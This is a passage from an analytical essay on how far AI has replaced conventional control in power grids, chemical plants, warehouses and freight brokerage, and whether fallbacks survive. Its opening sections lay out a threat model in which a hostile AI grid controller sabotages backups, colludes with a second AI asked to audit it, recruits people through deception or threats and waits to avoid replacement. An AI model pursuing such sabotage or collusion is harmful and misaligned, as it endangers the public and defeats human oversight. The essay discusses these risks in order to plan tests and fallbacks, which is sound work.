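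The premise that AI systems coordinate is the most damaging, because engineers would probably use AI to look for the sabotage. If they ask a second AI product to check the relay settings, and it is cooperating with the controller, it will tell them the settings are fine. Karnofsky raises this possibility for cybersecurity staff, whose AI assistants might be working with the attackers. Even if the assistants are honest, the staff cannot be sure of it, so they may have to rebuild a control system without their usual tools.

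A hostile controller might keep control without destroying the fallback. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists deterrence as one way a system can defend itself, and a credible threat to damage transformers could stop a utility from trying to switch over.

### Limits on sabotage

Someone has to open the cabinet to change the settings of an old relay that has no network connection, so even several hundred million AI systems could not do it by themselves. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could recruit people through payment, deception or threats, which is plausible for a few substations but much harder for thousands. The number of AI systems matters less when more of the fallback is physically separate, though backups may share unnoticed weaknesses with the controller.

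A hostile AI also needs electricity, so wrecking the grid may shut down its own data centres unless they generate their own power. It would do better to keep the grid running and ruin only people's ability to run it without AI. But that is harder than causing a blackout, because the AI has to damage the backup without disturbing the system in daily use.

Waiting has risks for the AI too. An auditor might find any file it alters. The MIRI essay observes that companies readily switch to a better AI when one appears, so a controller that plans to wait five years before acting may be replaced in the second. Replacing it would not protect the utility if the new system were also hostile and cooperated with the old one, as Karnofsky's scenario allows. But if the two systems had different goals, the new one might report any tampering it found.

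The sabotage argument is hard to test because a hostile controller would be expected to behave well until the end, so ten years without an incident would be poor evidence against it. Better evidence would come from giving capable AI agents the access a real controller has, but on a copy of a utility's systems, and telling them to disable the fallback without being caught. If they failed repeatedly, and people checked the results without help from AI, the argument would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if AI systems reliably exposed sabotage by other AI systems when they could have cooperated with those systems instead.

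Erosion and sabotage can also work together. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes both a slow catastrophe, as machine learning makes societies better at pursuing what they can measure, and sudden breakdowns caused by systems that have come to seek influence. A hostile controller that can wait benefits from every year in which the utility trains fewer dispatchers and closes more spare plants. It can speed up these cuts just by forecasting well, since good forecasts persuade the utility to make them. An audit would find no tampering because none would have occurred, so the utility would have to maintain its older system even without a reason to suspect the AI.

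## How much of power grid control AI has replaced

How easily a grid company could do without its AI depends on which older control methods it still runs. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from North America. Regional grid operators run dispatch and the electricity market across much of the continent, while utilities own local power lines and serve customers.

Two of these operators have described their AI in some detail. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) separates the uses already in service from those ERCOT is only considering. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), describes how California ISO is using language models to review maintenance requests.

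The table also covers private companies that sell power into the market. Some run virtual power plants, in which one company controls a large group of small devices, such as home batteries.

| Function | AI in service | Advises or commands | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Battery charge and large flexible loads at ERCOT | Advises | None named for these two forecasts |
| Checking market prices | None named; ERCOT is developing a tool | Not yet in use | ERCOT's written rules still ran in August 2025 |
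| Outage management | Nightly review of maintenance requests at the California ISO | Advises | Existing tools and human reviewers remain |
| Operator assistants | Procedure searches and alerts at the California ISO | Advises | Written procedures and staff remain |
| Contingency screening | None named; neural solvers are still research | Not yet in use | Conventional solvers run |
| Dispatch | None named | Not yet in use | Conventional solvers run |
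| Battery and virtual-power-plant bidding | Some power companies bid with AI | Can command, through the bid | Unknown |

### Forecasts and price checks

ERCOT's two forecasting tools cover fairly recent additions to the Texas grid. One predicts how much energy the batteries will hold, individually and in total. A dispatcher who knew only a battery's power rating might count on it for a whole evening, but a 100 MW battery with 50 MWh left can run at full output for only half an hour. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can change their demand quickly.

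Every hour, the tool averages forecasts from seven machine-learning models, most of them built from decision trees. A separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week hour by hour. The tools advise staff, who see the forecasts on an internal website they use to spot problems in the market.

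ERCOT does not name an older method that these tools replaced. Without them, staff would probably have to work from each battery's last known charge and call large customers to ask about their plans. That would make evenings with little spare supply harder to manage, but dispatch would continue.

One of ERCOT's proposals would layer machine learning on top of an existing program. The program uses a model of the system to predict inertia, the energy stored in rotating generators that slows a fall in frequency. Machine learning would correct this prediction, and engineers could remove the correction and still have the original. For ordinary demand, though, ERCOT writes that traditional forecasting often misses rapid shifts now that the grid has so much wind and solar power. If those misses keep growing, the old forecast will become a worse fallback each year, even if operators keep running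 it.

ERCOT's price checks were still conventional in August 2025. Its dispatch program takes in data from many sources, and most price anomalies in the Texas market turned out to come from bad input data. Staff looked for these with a set of written rules, which was slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that combines machine learning with standard statistical tests. One of the tests computes a z-score:

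z = (observed value − average) ÷ standard deviation

If prices at a location average $40 with a standard deviation of $10, a price of $90 has a z-score of 5 and is worth investigating. ERCOT reports that the tool finds causes faster in early trials.

ERCOT's solver was working properly but from wrong numbers, and people took six months to notice some of them. An operator who switched off an AI controller and returned to conventional software such as this solver would therefore also need a way to check the solver's inputs. The old rules would take few resources to keep running after the new tool arrives, but ERCOT has not announced whether it will keep them.

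### Outage review in California

Owners of power lines and generators have to clear maintenance with the grid operator before they take equipment out of service. The California ISO reviews these requests for its own grid and, as a reliability coordinator, for much of the western United States. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 new generator requests a day, another 200 for transmission, and about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours, or five eight-hour shifts, which is at most three and a half minutes per request.

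Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the California tool, and he was writing up a panel at a 2026 engineering conference where Gopinathan presented the California results. As he describes it, the tool divides the work among several agents:

1. Every night, one agent reviews the next day's requests, more than 500 of them in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model and how it would affect the market, compares it with past outages, and flags anomalies.
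2. Another agent answers reviewers' questions about operating procedures and past requests, and cites the documents it used.
3. During the day, a third agent watches critical outages and sends an alert if conditions change.
4. A reviewer looks at the evidence and makes the decision.

For the second step, Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes employees combing through hundreds of PDFs of operating procedures, and says the tool can now point them to the three documents and the paragraphs most likely to matter. Khuhro calls some of the agents autonomous. He says they analyse, monitor and advise, and that an event can start them without a request from staff, but he does not describe them operating any equipment.

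It is less clear how far the tool has moved beyond a trial. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes it as a pilot project, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan planned to let users test a prototype by the end of 2025. Khuhro writes that it is now live in production. These accounts are consistent if the tool entered service in 2026, but the claim of production use comes from the company that sells it.

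Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that the tool adds to the automation operators already have, and that its suggestions will remain advisory. The tool is therefore layered on existing software, but it could still replace some of the engineers' work. The California ISO hopes it will free engineers from repetitive checking for more valuable work. If it does, and the engineers move on, returning to manual review would require about 40 hours of skilled work a day from people who no longer do it. Neither Khuhro nor the California ISO gives a figure for how much reviewing time the tool has saved so far, which would be the best sign of whether this shift has begun.

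An advisory tool can also affect operations without issuing a command, because the details of each request go into market calculations and reliability studies. Suppose a request gives the wrong end date for work on a major line, the tool misses the error, and a busy reviewer approves it. The studies will then count the line as available on a day when it is still out of service. The reviewer makes the final decision, but has only three and a half minutes to make it, and perhaps less if managers come to expect the AI's pace of about one request a second.

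The tool also maps how much spare generating capacity each area of the western grid has after planned outages, which nobody had done before. Operators who lost the map would be back where they were in 2025, which is tolerable if they haven't changed how they work since.

### Assistants for the control room

Other assistants are further from service. At the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design in which language-model agents fetch grid data from a shared store and call conventional power-flow solvers, as the GridMind prototype does. An agent would look for overloaded lines or voltages outside their limits, work out a remedy, and have the solver test whether the grid could still survive a failure after the change. Anderson's group says this structure is necessary because language models invent categories of data and sometimes write a query in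 the wrong language despite instructions.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) envisions a broader role for AI, helping operators interpret alarms, choose between options and take action, including dispatching generators and switching lines. EPRI wants people to keep manual control authority throughout. ERCOT's list of possible uses for language models includes emergency advice, such as when to cut off customers to protect the grid. These are still plans, but if utilities carry them out, AI will advise dispatchers on the decisions where they have the least time to disagree with it.

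### Contingency screening and dispatch

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* puts the number of possible failures that control-room software has to test at around 10,000 for MISO, the operator for 15 American states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. Testing every pair of failures would be far harder, because 10,000 single failures make

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million pairs

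If a solver needed a hundredth of a second for each pair, one processor would take almost six days to solve them all. ERCOT has a milder version of this problem. Its optimal power flow calculation takes so long that staff have to limit what they study in real time, and ERCOT lists machine learning as a possible way to speed it up.

Brookhaven is researching a neural solver, a network trained to estimate the state of the grid much faster than a conventional solver can calculate it. If it were deployed, an operator could use the network to rank all the cases and have the conventional solver recalculate the worst 200. This would layer AI on top of the conventional solver, so removing the network would leave a working solver that covers fewer cases.

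As with better forecasts, the operator might use up the margin it gained, in this case by loading its lines more heavily. If it then lost the neural network, it might have to run expensive local plants or cut some power deliveries. Dangerous cases that the neural network had ranked as harmless would also never reach the conventional solver, unless staff checked some of the rejected cases at random.

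Dispatch seems to have changed least. Neither the California ISO nor ERCOT describes an AI system that sets generators' output, and ERCOT's list of current machine-learning uses includes only forecasting and the price check, which is still in development. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because engineers hesitate to trust recommendations whose reasoning they cannot follow. NERC's security standards also make it hard to use rented cloud computers for critical grid systems. Mondaq (2026), a legal overview of AI for power companies, adds that it may be hard to make an AI model that changes often comply with NERC's rules on software changes.

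Staffing also slows the adoption of AI. ERCOT has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools. But these staff understand the conventional programs, which would help if ERCOT had to fall back on them.

Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. Anderson's laboratory pointed to demonstrated ways to build cloud software for control rooms that meets the security standards. EPRI is looking at language models that a utility can run on its own computers with no outside connection. AI's absence from dispatch in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that it will still be absent in 2030.

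All the deployments above are North American, and grids elsewhere may have gone further. In Europe, *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts about where machine learning could improve grid control. Marot, who works for the French transmission operator RTE, argues that operators must change how they do research and development if they want to move faster while keeping testing rigorous.

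Claims about Chinese grid companies need particular care, because "AI dispatch" could mean that AI forecasts, advises or issues commands. Checking such a claim requires knowing whether a person can refuse the AI's instruction in the time available, and whether the company still runs its conventional dispatch program every day. If AI dispatched a provincial grid for an afternoon while the conventional program ran beside it, that would be impressive engineering, but AI would not have replaced the program.

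### Battery and virtual-power-plant bidding

AI probably affects dispatch most directly through the companies that sell power. Mondaq reports that generating companies increasingly use AI to bid into electricity markets. These bids help determine which equipment runs.

If bidding software offers the output of a 100 MW battery at $200 per megawatt-hour, the grid operator's solver will normally call on that battery only when the local price reaches $200. If nobody reviews the bid, the software has in effect decided when the battery runs, even though a conventional program sends the instruction. In a virtual power plant made up of thousands of home batteries, the software may also choose which devices respond, and so command them directly.

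A single large battery seems fairly easy to run without AI. A trader could bid by hand or follow a rule such as charging at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and discharging in the early evening. The owner would earn less, but the grid would still get most of the benefit. A virtual power plant is harder because no trader can manage thousands of devices one at a time, so the company would need a simpler program that can still reach them. Owners have some reason to prepare, since according to Mondaq, a company faces financial penalties if its AI leaves it unable to deliver promised power during a shortage.

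Switching many bidders at once could cause a separate problem for the grid operator. ERCOT is considering machine learning to predict when batteries will charge and discharge. Such a model would be trained on data from batteries that AI was already bidding. If their owners all went back to simple rules on the same day, the batteries would behave in ways missing from that data, and ERCOT's forecast would get worse when its staff most needed it. Mondaq also warns that companies using similar models might coordinate their bids without intending to. Its concern is market manipulation, but one fault in a shared model could also affect many bidders at once.

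### What adoption surveys measure

Work published in 2024 mostly describes preparation for using AI. In 2022 CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group to study how AI would affect the operation and control of networks, and the group finished in mid-2024. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports lessons from experiments at PJM, the largest American grid operator, and concludes that AI has enormous potential that will take time to realize.

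In April 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 American investor-owned utility companies. All 60 companies were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, 68% generative AI, and 42% physical AI such as robots and drones. Another 38%, or about 23 companies, were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which Deloitte defines as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out tasks with minimal human direction.

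If the 60 were a random sample from a much larger population, the margin of error on the 38% would be about

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. The more serious limits concern what the survey covered. Deloitte was studying resilience to storms, fires and other hazards, with an emphasis on map-based data, and many of its examples concern inspecting equipment, trimming trees and routing repair crews. When Deloitte writes of "dispatch systems" that AI can optimise, it means the dispatch of crews. The operators that dispatch generators across much of the United States, such as ERCOT and the California ISO, are not investor-owned utilities and fall outside the sample.

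The category of traditional AI is also very broad. Deloitte includes "optimization algorithms that inform decisions based on historical data", which could cover some of the conventional software that people would fall back on. ERCOT defines machine learning similarly broadly, and its list of techniques begins with linear regression, the method behind older forecasting formulas. Under definitions like these, a utility could report 100% AI adoption while still using the forecasting methods it had in 1995.

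The combined heading "piloting or deploying" also means that a company that tried an agent for a month counts the same as one that relies on it every day. But Deloitte reports that deployments outnumbered pilots in 19 of the 20 uses it asked about, which means much of this AI is in real use. Deployment was highest for equipment inspection, early fault detection and outage management. It ranged from 35% to 52% across the infrastructure maintenance uses and from 32% to 37% in planning and design.

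But even a clean count of deployments would not measure replacement, because a company can deploy AI without retiring anything. If a is the share of companies using an agent for some function, and r is the share of those that have retired the older method, then

share that have replaced the older method = a × r

The 38% were surely not all using agents for the same function. Even if they were, the share that had replaced the older method could be anywhere from zero to 38%, depending on r. Deloitte did not publish r, and neither ERCOT nor the California ISO publishes a comparable figure for its own functions.

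One of the survey's results suggests that older systems are still in place. Among companies without a centralised or integrated system for map-based data, 51% named legacy systems and architecture as one of the three main obstacles to making more use of such data. This is mildly reassuring for now, but managers who see older systems as an obstacle may spend part of an AI budget on removing them.

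### The state inquiries

American regulators have only recently begun to ask utilities what AI they use. In August 2026, Mondaq found no state utility commission with formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened an inquiry, on 24 March. In the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), the commissioner asks electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe their use of AI, including in planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission plans to hold a workshop before the end of the year. The announcement describes AI mainly as a source of savings and reliability that the regulator needs to understand.

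New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The first reports are due within 60 days, by mid-November. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the commission wants to know which types of AI utilities use and how, and will use the answers when deciding what to regulate. An official at the state's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a new category of risk. National Grid, one of the affected utilities, promised to provide its AI inventory.

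The New York regulators also seem to have considered dependence on AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that they were concerned about utilities' increasing use of AI to manage their systems, and that the audit covers gas and water as well as electricity. An inventory of AI systems shows where utilities might depend on AI, but establishing whether they do would also require them to report what they could run with each system switched off. The published accounts of the order do not mention such a requirement.

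Connecticut may ask its utilities for details of how they use AI. In October, the state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned its utility regulator for a review, citing statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, the petition asks for details of each AI system, its outside suppliers and the level of human oversight. Attorney General William Tong said that the utilities certainly use AI but that the extent is not public. A report on oversight would still not show whether staff could do the work without the AI.

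### What is layered, replaced and uncounted

On this evidence, if ERCOT or the California ISO switched off its AI, it would probably keep dispatching power with the same solvers it uses today. Staff would review maintenance requests more slowly and know less about the batteries on their grid. Both operators have added AI to their existing dispatch systems, and neither has reported retiring a conventional dispatch or contingency program because AI had replaced it.

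AI is more likely to have replaced older methods in places that a list of control software would leave out. In California, replacement would mean that analysts stop reviewing outages by hand. In the battery business, it may have happened from the start, since a company that began with AI bidding never had an older method to retire. CISA notes that some control devices now come with AI built in, so utilities could also have replaced functions without knowing it.

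Adding three questions to New York's twice-yearly reports would be a first step toward measuring how much of power grid control AI has replaced. For each AI system, a utility could state what would do the job if the system were disconnected, whether that substitute receives current data, and when staff last relied on it for a full day.

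## How much of logistics and plant control AI has replaced

Factories, warehouses and freight companies don't have to keep a whole region supplied, as grid operators do, so they are freer to hand control to AI and drop their older systems. Some plants already let AI command equipment without a person approving each step, which neither ERCOT nor the California ISO reports doing. But the best-documented of these plants kept their older controls. AI has replaced more in freight brokerage, where the older method was mostly people making phone calls.

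### Cooling systems

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, which managers could accept or reject. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this advisory version produced the 40% saving that the MIRI essay cites. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether they could get the savings without the work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling at several data centres directly.

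Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The AI discards actions that would break a safety limit or that it has little confidence in, and picks the remaining ones with the lowest predicted energy use.
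4. The data centre's own control system checks those actions against a separate set of limits and carries them out.

Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control would then pass to the kind of on-site rules most automated plants use. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system would automatically switch to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao don't report anyone needing either safeguard.

Going back to the rules would have cost energy. If an AI controller cuts energy use by a fraction s, switching it off raises energy use by

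s ÷ (1 − s)

The AI cut cooling energy by about 12% when it first took control and by about 30% nine months later. Switching back to the rules would therefore have raised cooling energy by about 14% at the start and 43% at the end, even though the rules had not got worse. If a data centre had used the saved electricity to run more servers, it might have had to turn some of them off.

Google probably still uses AI for cooling, but it is hard to tell exactly what it runs today. In January, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described the system as currently covering Google's whole fleet. But the magazine conflates the 2016 adviser with the later controller and repeats the 40% figure, so it is weak evidence about current practice. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that AI cooling is spreading among data centres, and that the industry still cites Google's 2016 result as its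 benchmark. For a fallback, it matters more whether Google's engineers have kept the on-site rules up to date for newer equipment.

DeepMind and Google later tried a similar system in two places with the building-controls company Trane. One was a university campus, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used an AI that learns from experience which actions earn the highest reward, in this case the lowest energy use. It samples about 100,000 possible sets of equipment settings at a time. Several neural networks predict the results of each set a, and the AI keeps the set only if

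μ꜀(a) + α × σ꜀(a) ≤ u

μ꜀ is the average prediction for a quantity, such as water temperature, that must stay below the limit u. σ꜀ is how much the networks disagree, and α sets the level of caution. From the sets that pass, the AI usually chooses the one with the lowest value of the same expression for energy. If none passes, it returns control to the building's existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

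The AI saved about 9% of cooling energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex. To compare it fairly with the old rules in similar weather, Luo and colleagues alternated between the two. The old controller therefore ran the whole plant on many days, which also tested the fallback repeatedly. Other plants could do the same with little loss of savings. A plant that went back to its old rules for one day in 30 would lose a thirtieth of the saving, or 0.3% to 0.4% of its cooling energy.

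According to the survey, the evidence comes from two experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey also says that the claim that Google's data centres use reinforcement learning still needs a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to Google's. Whether Google uses reinforcement learning matters little for a fallback, because the same on-site rules would take over either way.

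### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Conventional software already controlled both cooling systems before AI did, but it didn't control the purification column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it by heating it in this tall column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. If the liquid level in the column drifts, quality suffers. Steam can supply the heat, but waste heat from elsewhere in the plant is cheaper.

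Most process plants control levels like this one with a PID controller, which sets a valve by the rule

valve setting = Kₚ × e + Kᵢ × ∫e dt + K_d × de/dt

where e is the gap between the wanted level and the measured one. The three terms respond to the present gap, the gap that has built up over time and the speed at which the gap is changing. Engineers choose the constants. Many plants add advanced process control, in which a mathematical model of the process adjusts the targets of the PID controllers.

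Neither method worked for this column. Rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly, and the controller had to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the system's supplier, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day.

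The supplier is Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. Its engineers first trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the plant, then checked the model's choices against past and live data. For six months the AI only advised, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system. The AI moved the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met their standards and that staff basically only had to monitor the column.

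The AI went back into service after a maintenance shutdown that spring, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. All these results come from Yokogawa and its customer, and both have reasons to present them favorably.

Operators can stop the AI and return to the conventional control system. Unlike Google's, that system never controlled these valves well enough to run unattended, so people would have to go back to adjusting them day and night. Yokogawa claims that the AI uses 40% less steam to hold the level than manual control did, so going back would raise that steam use by about two thirds. The plant would probably keep producing, but at higher cost and with more work for its staff.

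The fallback at Yokkaichi is therefore the operators' skill at running the column by hand. When ENEOS adopted the AI, one of its managers listed the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's severe challenges, and operators hired since 2022 may never have controlled the column manually for a full shift. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* includes an interview with the plant's staff, one of whom recalls that operators called several times during the trial to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and staff say they learn from watching it. Staff put the AI's reliability at 100% and said that if a new version they were building didn't work, they could go back to the current one, which makes manual control the second backup.

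ENEOS chose a task that conventional control had not solved, and left its working PID controllers alone. It also kept the existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe actions whatever the AI does. This is careful engineering, but if other plants follow the same principle, they will first give AI the tasks that conventional software does badly, and only people will be able to take those tasks back.

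Yokogawa (2025) has since put several coordinated AI agents in control of part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with an amine solution. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened far less, though the evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa connected the agents to its existing control system to use that system's safety functions. If the agents stopped, operators would presumably run the unit with that system and intervene more often, as they did before. The announcement doesn't describe a test of this, and taking back control of a whole unit is a bigger job than taking back control of two valves.

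### Warehouse robots and delivery routes

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots. Many of them carry shelves of goods to the people who pack orders, and software has to keep them from blocking one another. Amazon announced in 2025 that an AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate their movement and improve their travel time by 10%. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes DeepFleet as a traffic management system for thousands of robots.

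The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), makes more modest claims. It presents four models that predict where robots will go, trained on records of robots in Amazon's warehouses. A central coordinator assigns the robots' tasks, and the models forecast the resulting movements. When the most accurate model predicted a minute ahead in tests on seven warehouse floors, its paths were about 9 metres from the real ones on average, and its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. Amazon's researchers hoped the models would eventually be useful for "applications beyond simulation", such as forecasting congestion and changing routes to avoid it.

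The announcement and the paper could both be accurate if Amazon moved quickly from prediction to control, or if a forecast that feeds the coordinator counts as coordination. In the second case, DeepFleet is a layer added to a coordinator that could still hand out tasks without it, though the robots would spend about 11% more time travelling if the claimed 10% reduction is right. The paper names conventional methods that researchers have used to plan robots' paths. In conflict-based search, for example, a program plans each robot's path separately, finds where two would collide and replans one of them. According to the paper, such methods struggle once the model of a robot includes realistic physical limits. The paper doesn't identify the program that Amazon's own warehouses used before.

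If Amazon did retire its older coordination software, people could not take its place, because nobody can steer thousands of robots by hand. A warehouse therefore depends more on software than the column at Yokkaichi does, where manual control is tiring but possible. DeepFleet probably displaced few workers, because software was already moving the robots.

Delivery routing is harder to classify. Carriers have long used optimisation programs to decide the order of a driver's stops. A machine-learning model can improve the inputs by predicting traffic or how long a driver will need to park. If the carrier disconnects the model, the program can use average times instead. But a carrier that lets a machine-learning model choose the whole route may have stopped maintaining the older program. Drivers who know their area could still put 30 parcels in a sensible order, but they couldn't easily decide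 which of 500 vans should carry each parcel.

### Freight brokerage

A freight broker finds trucks, ships and aircraft for companies with goods to move, and usually owns few of them. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, has published the most about its AI agents. Among other things, they follow up on missed pickups of small shipments that share a truck with other customers' goods. Teams used to spend over half the day on this, checking carriers' websites, phoning them and updating customers. If they couldn't find out what had happened, they ordered another truck, which often arrived when the freight was already gone or still not ready.

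C.H. Robinson now uses one AI agent to phone the carrier and another to decide what to do next, and they can handle 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. The company claims that this has automated 95% of the checks, cut unnecessary return trips by 42% and saved over 350 hours of manual work a day. It would need about 44 people working eight-hour shifts each day to do that work manually.

In October 2026, C.H. Robinson described agents that have set and sent over 80,000 price quotes for sea and air freight. Each quote takes them two or three minutes, while staff used to need a day for air and two or three days for sea. While preparing a quote, the agents can suggest a port and an inland route, and they choose the centre that combines small shipments into larger loads. People in two time zones used to phone every terminal to ask about port fees, which change constantly. The German text of the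 announcement adds that agents began handling sea-freight bookings in China in August, and that the company plans to extend this worldwide in early 2027.

C.H. Robinson has cut its staff over the same period. Citing the annual report, Fruitnet's *Robinson Fresh owner secures bigger profit thanks to continued restructuring* reports an 11.5% fall in employee numbers in 2025, alongside a restructuring programme meant to make a smaller workforce more productive. The company also offered some leaders voluntary buyouts. FreightWaves' *Headcount falls at C.H. Robinson as automation, AI reshape brokerage* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said about 160 people received the offer and roughly 26 accepted.

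Freight demand was weak and the company's revenue fell 8.4% in 2025, which would have been a reason to cut staff even without AI. However, operating income rose 18.8%, and FreightWaves' *At C.H. Robinson, improved profitability, productivity and a lot fewer workers* describes executives repeatedly crediting productivity. The agents probably explain some of the cuts, but these figures aren't enough to determine how many.

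The productivity claims give a rough idea of what would happen without the agents. Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie's C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* reports the company's claim that they let each employee process 40% more shipments a day. If that is right and the agents stopped, the same staff could process only

1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71%

of the current volume, and the company would need 40% more people to make up the difference. It also intends to "decouple headcount from volume growth", according to C.H. Robinson's *Q4 2025 earnings summary*. If freight demand recovers and the company doesn't hire, the gap will widen without a single further dismissal.

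Some of C.H. Robinson's older software is still in use, since an executive described the agents as augmenting the company's existing automation. But that software didn't phone carriers or decide what to do about a missing pallet. The company now calls AI "part of the operating system of the business" and employs more than 450 engineers and data scientists who build its agents. They might repair a failed agent quickly but would be less able to replace brokers who know which carrier to call.

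### Interruptions, backups and other suppliers

The owner of a process plant pays for most interruptions itself, in spoiled product and idle equipment. That may be why Google and ENEOS both made sure their operators could take over. A utility's customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. A broker is between the two. It loses commission when its systems stop, but the factory waiting for parts may lose far more.

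The law also protects different things in each sector. The backup rules for North American control centres exist because the grid has to stay on. Safety rules for hazardous plants are mostly about preventing accidents, and a plant can satisfy them by shutting down safely. The interlocks at Yokkaichi protect people from a bad command to a valve, but they can't run butadiene production. Freight brokers in the United States need a licence and a financial bond, but neither requires them to keep enough staff to work by phone.

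If a freight broker fails, a company can use another broker or book a truck directly, whereas a household can't switch to another power grid. Having alternatives makes one company's failure much less serious, although it can still disrupt many people, as Southwest Airlines' scheduling failure did in 2022. Alternatives help much less when several companies fail together. Suppose ten brokers of equal size share a market and each could handle 10% more freight at short notice. If one stops, the other nine can absorb 90% of its freight. If three stop, the remaining seven can absorb only 23% of their freight. Brokers that cut staff and rely on AI agents for extra capacity would also have less room to help if they had to switch off their own agents.

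### From a running system to none

Only the two building trials have records of repeated returns to the older controller. The placing of the other cases depends on what companies say their staff could do, or on what the system's design implies.

| Position | Case | What would take over | How sure the placing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system still running | Cooling in the two building trials | The existing rule-based controller | High for the trials, unknown since |
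| Older system on standby | Google's data-centre cooling | On-site rules | High for 2018, low for 2026 |
| Older system in service, with more manual work | Gas treatment at Fadhili | The plant's control system and its operators | Moderate, with no published test |
| Older system probably in service | Amazon's warehouse robots | The central coordinator, without DeepFleet's forecasts | Low |
| Older system probably in service | Delivery routing | An optimisation program using average travel times | Low, and likely to vary between carriers |
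| No adequate older software, but staff remain | The two valves at Yokkaichi | Operators adjusting them by hand | High for the software, moderate for the operators' skill |
| No adequate older software, and fewer staff | Missed pickups and price quotes at C.H. Robinson | The remaining staff, by phone and website | Moderate, because the number of jobs lost to AI is unknown |
| No older system exists | The daily missed-pickup data that C.H. Robinson's agents collect for carriers | Nothing, though freight moved without it before | Fairly high |

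## Whether older software could do the job

Engineers had good methods for scheduling power stations and planning deliveries decades before machine learning, and grid operators still use them every day. For most of these tasks, engineers can therefore easily find an older program that can produce some kind of plan, but it is harder to know how much worse that plan would be and whether the program could take over before the system became unrecoverable.

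### Scheduling a grid

The simplest form of economic dispatch covers a single moment and assumes that the plants are already running. Real schedules cover many periods and also settle which plants to start. Let Pᵢₜ be the output of generator i in period t, and let uᵢₜ be 1 if the generator is on and 0 if it is off. Cᵢ is its running cost, Sᵢ is the cost of starting it, and yᵢₜ is 1 in a period when it starts. A solver has to

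minimise Σₜ Σᵢ [Cᵢ(Pᵢₜ) + Sᵢ × yᵢₜ]

while meeting these constraints in every period:

- Σᵢ Pᵢₜ = Dₜ, so that supply equals demand
- uᵢₜ × minimumᵢ ≤ Pᵢₜ ≤ uᵢₜ × maximumᵢ, so that each running generator stays within its limits
- |Pᵢₜ − Pᵢ,ₜ₋₁| ≤ Rᵢ, so that no running generator changes output faster than it can
- Σᵢ (uᵢₜ × maximumᵢ − Pᵢₜ) ≥ Qₜ, so that Qₜ megawatts stay in reserve
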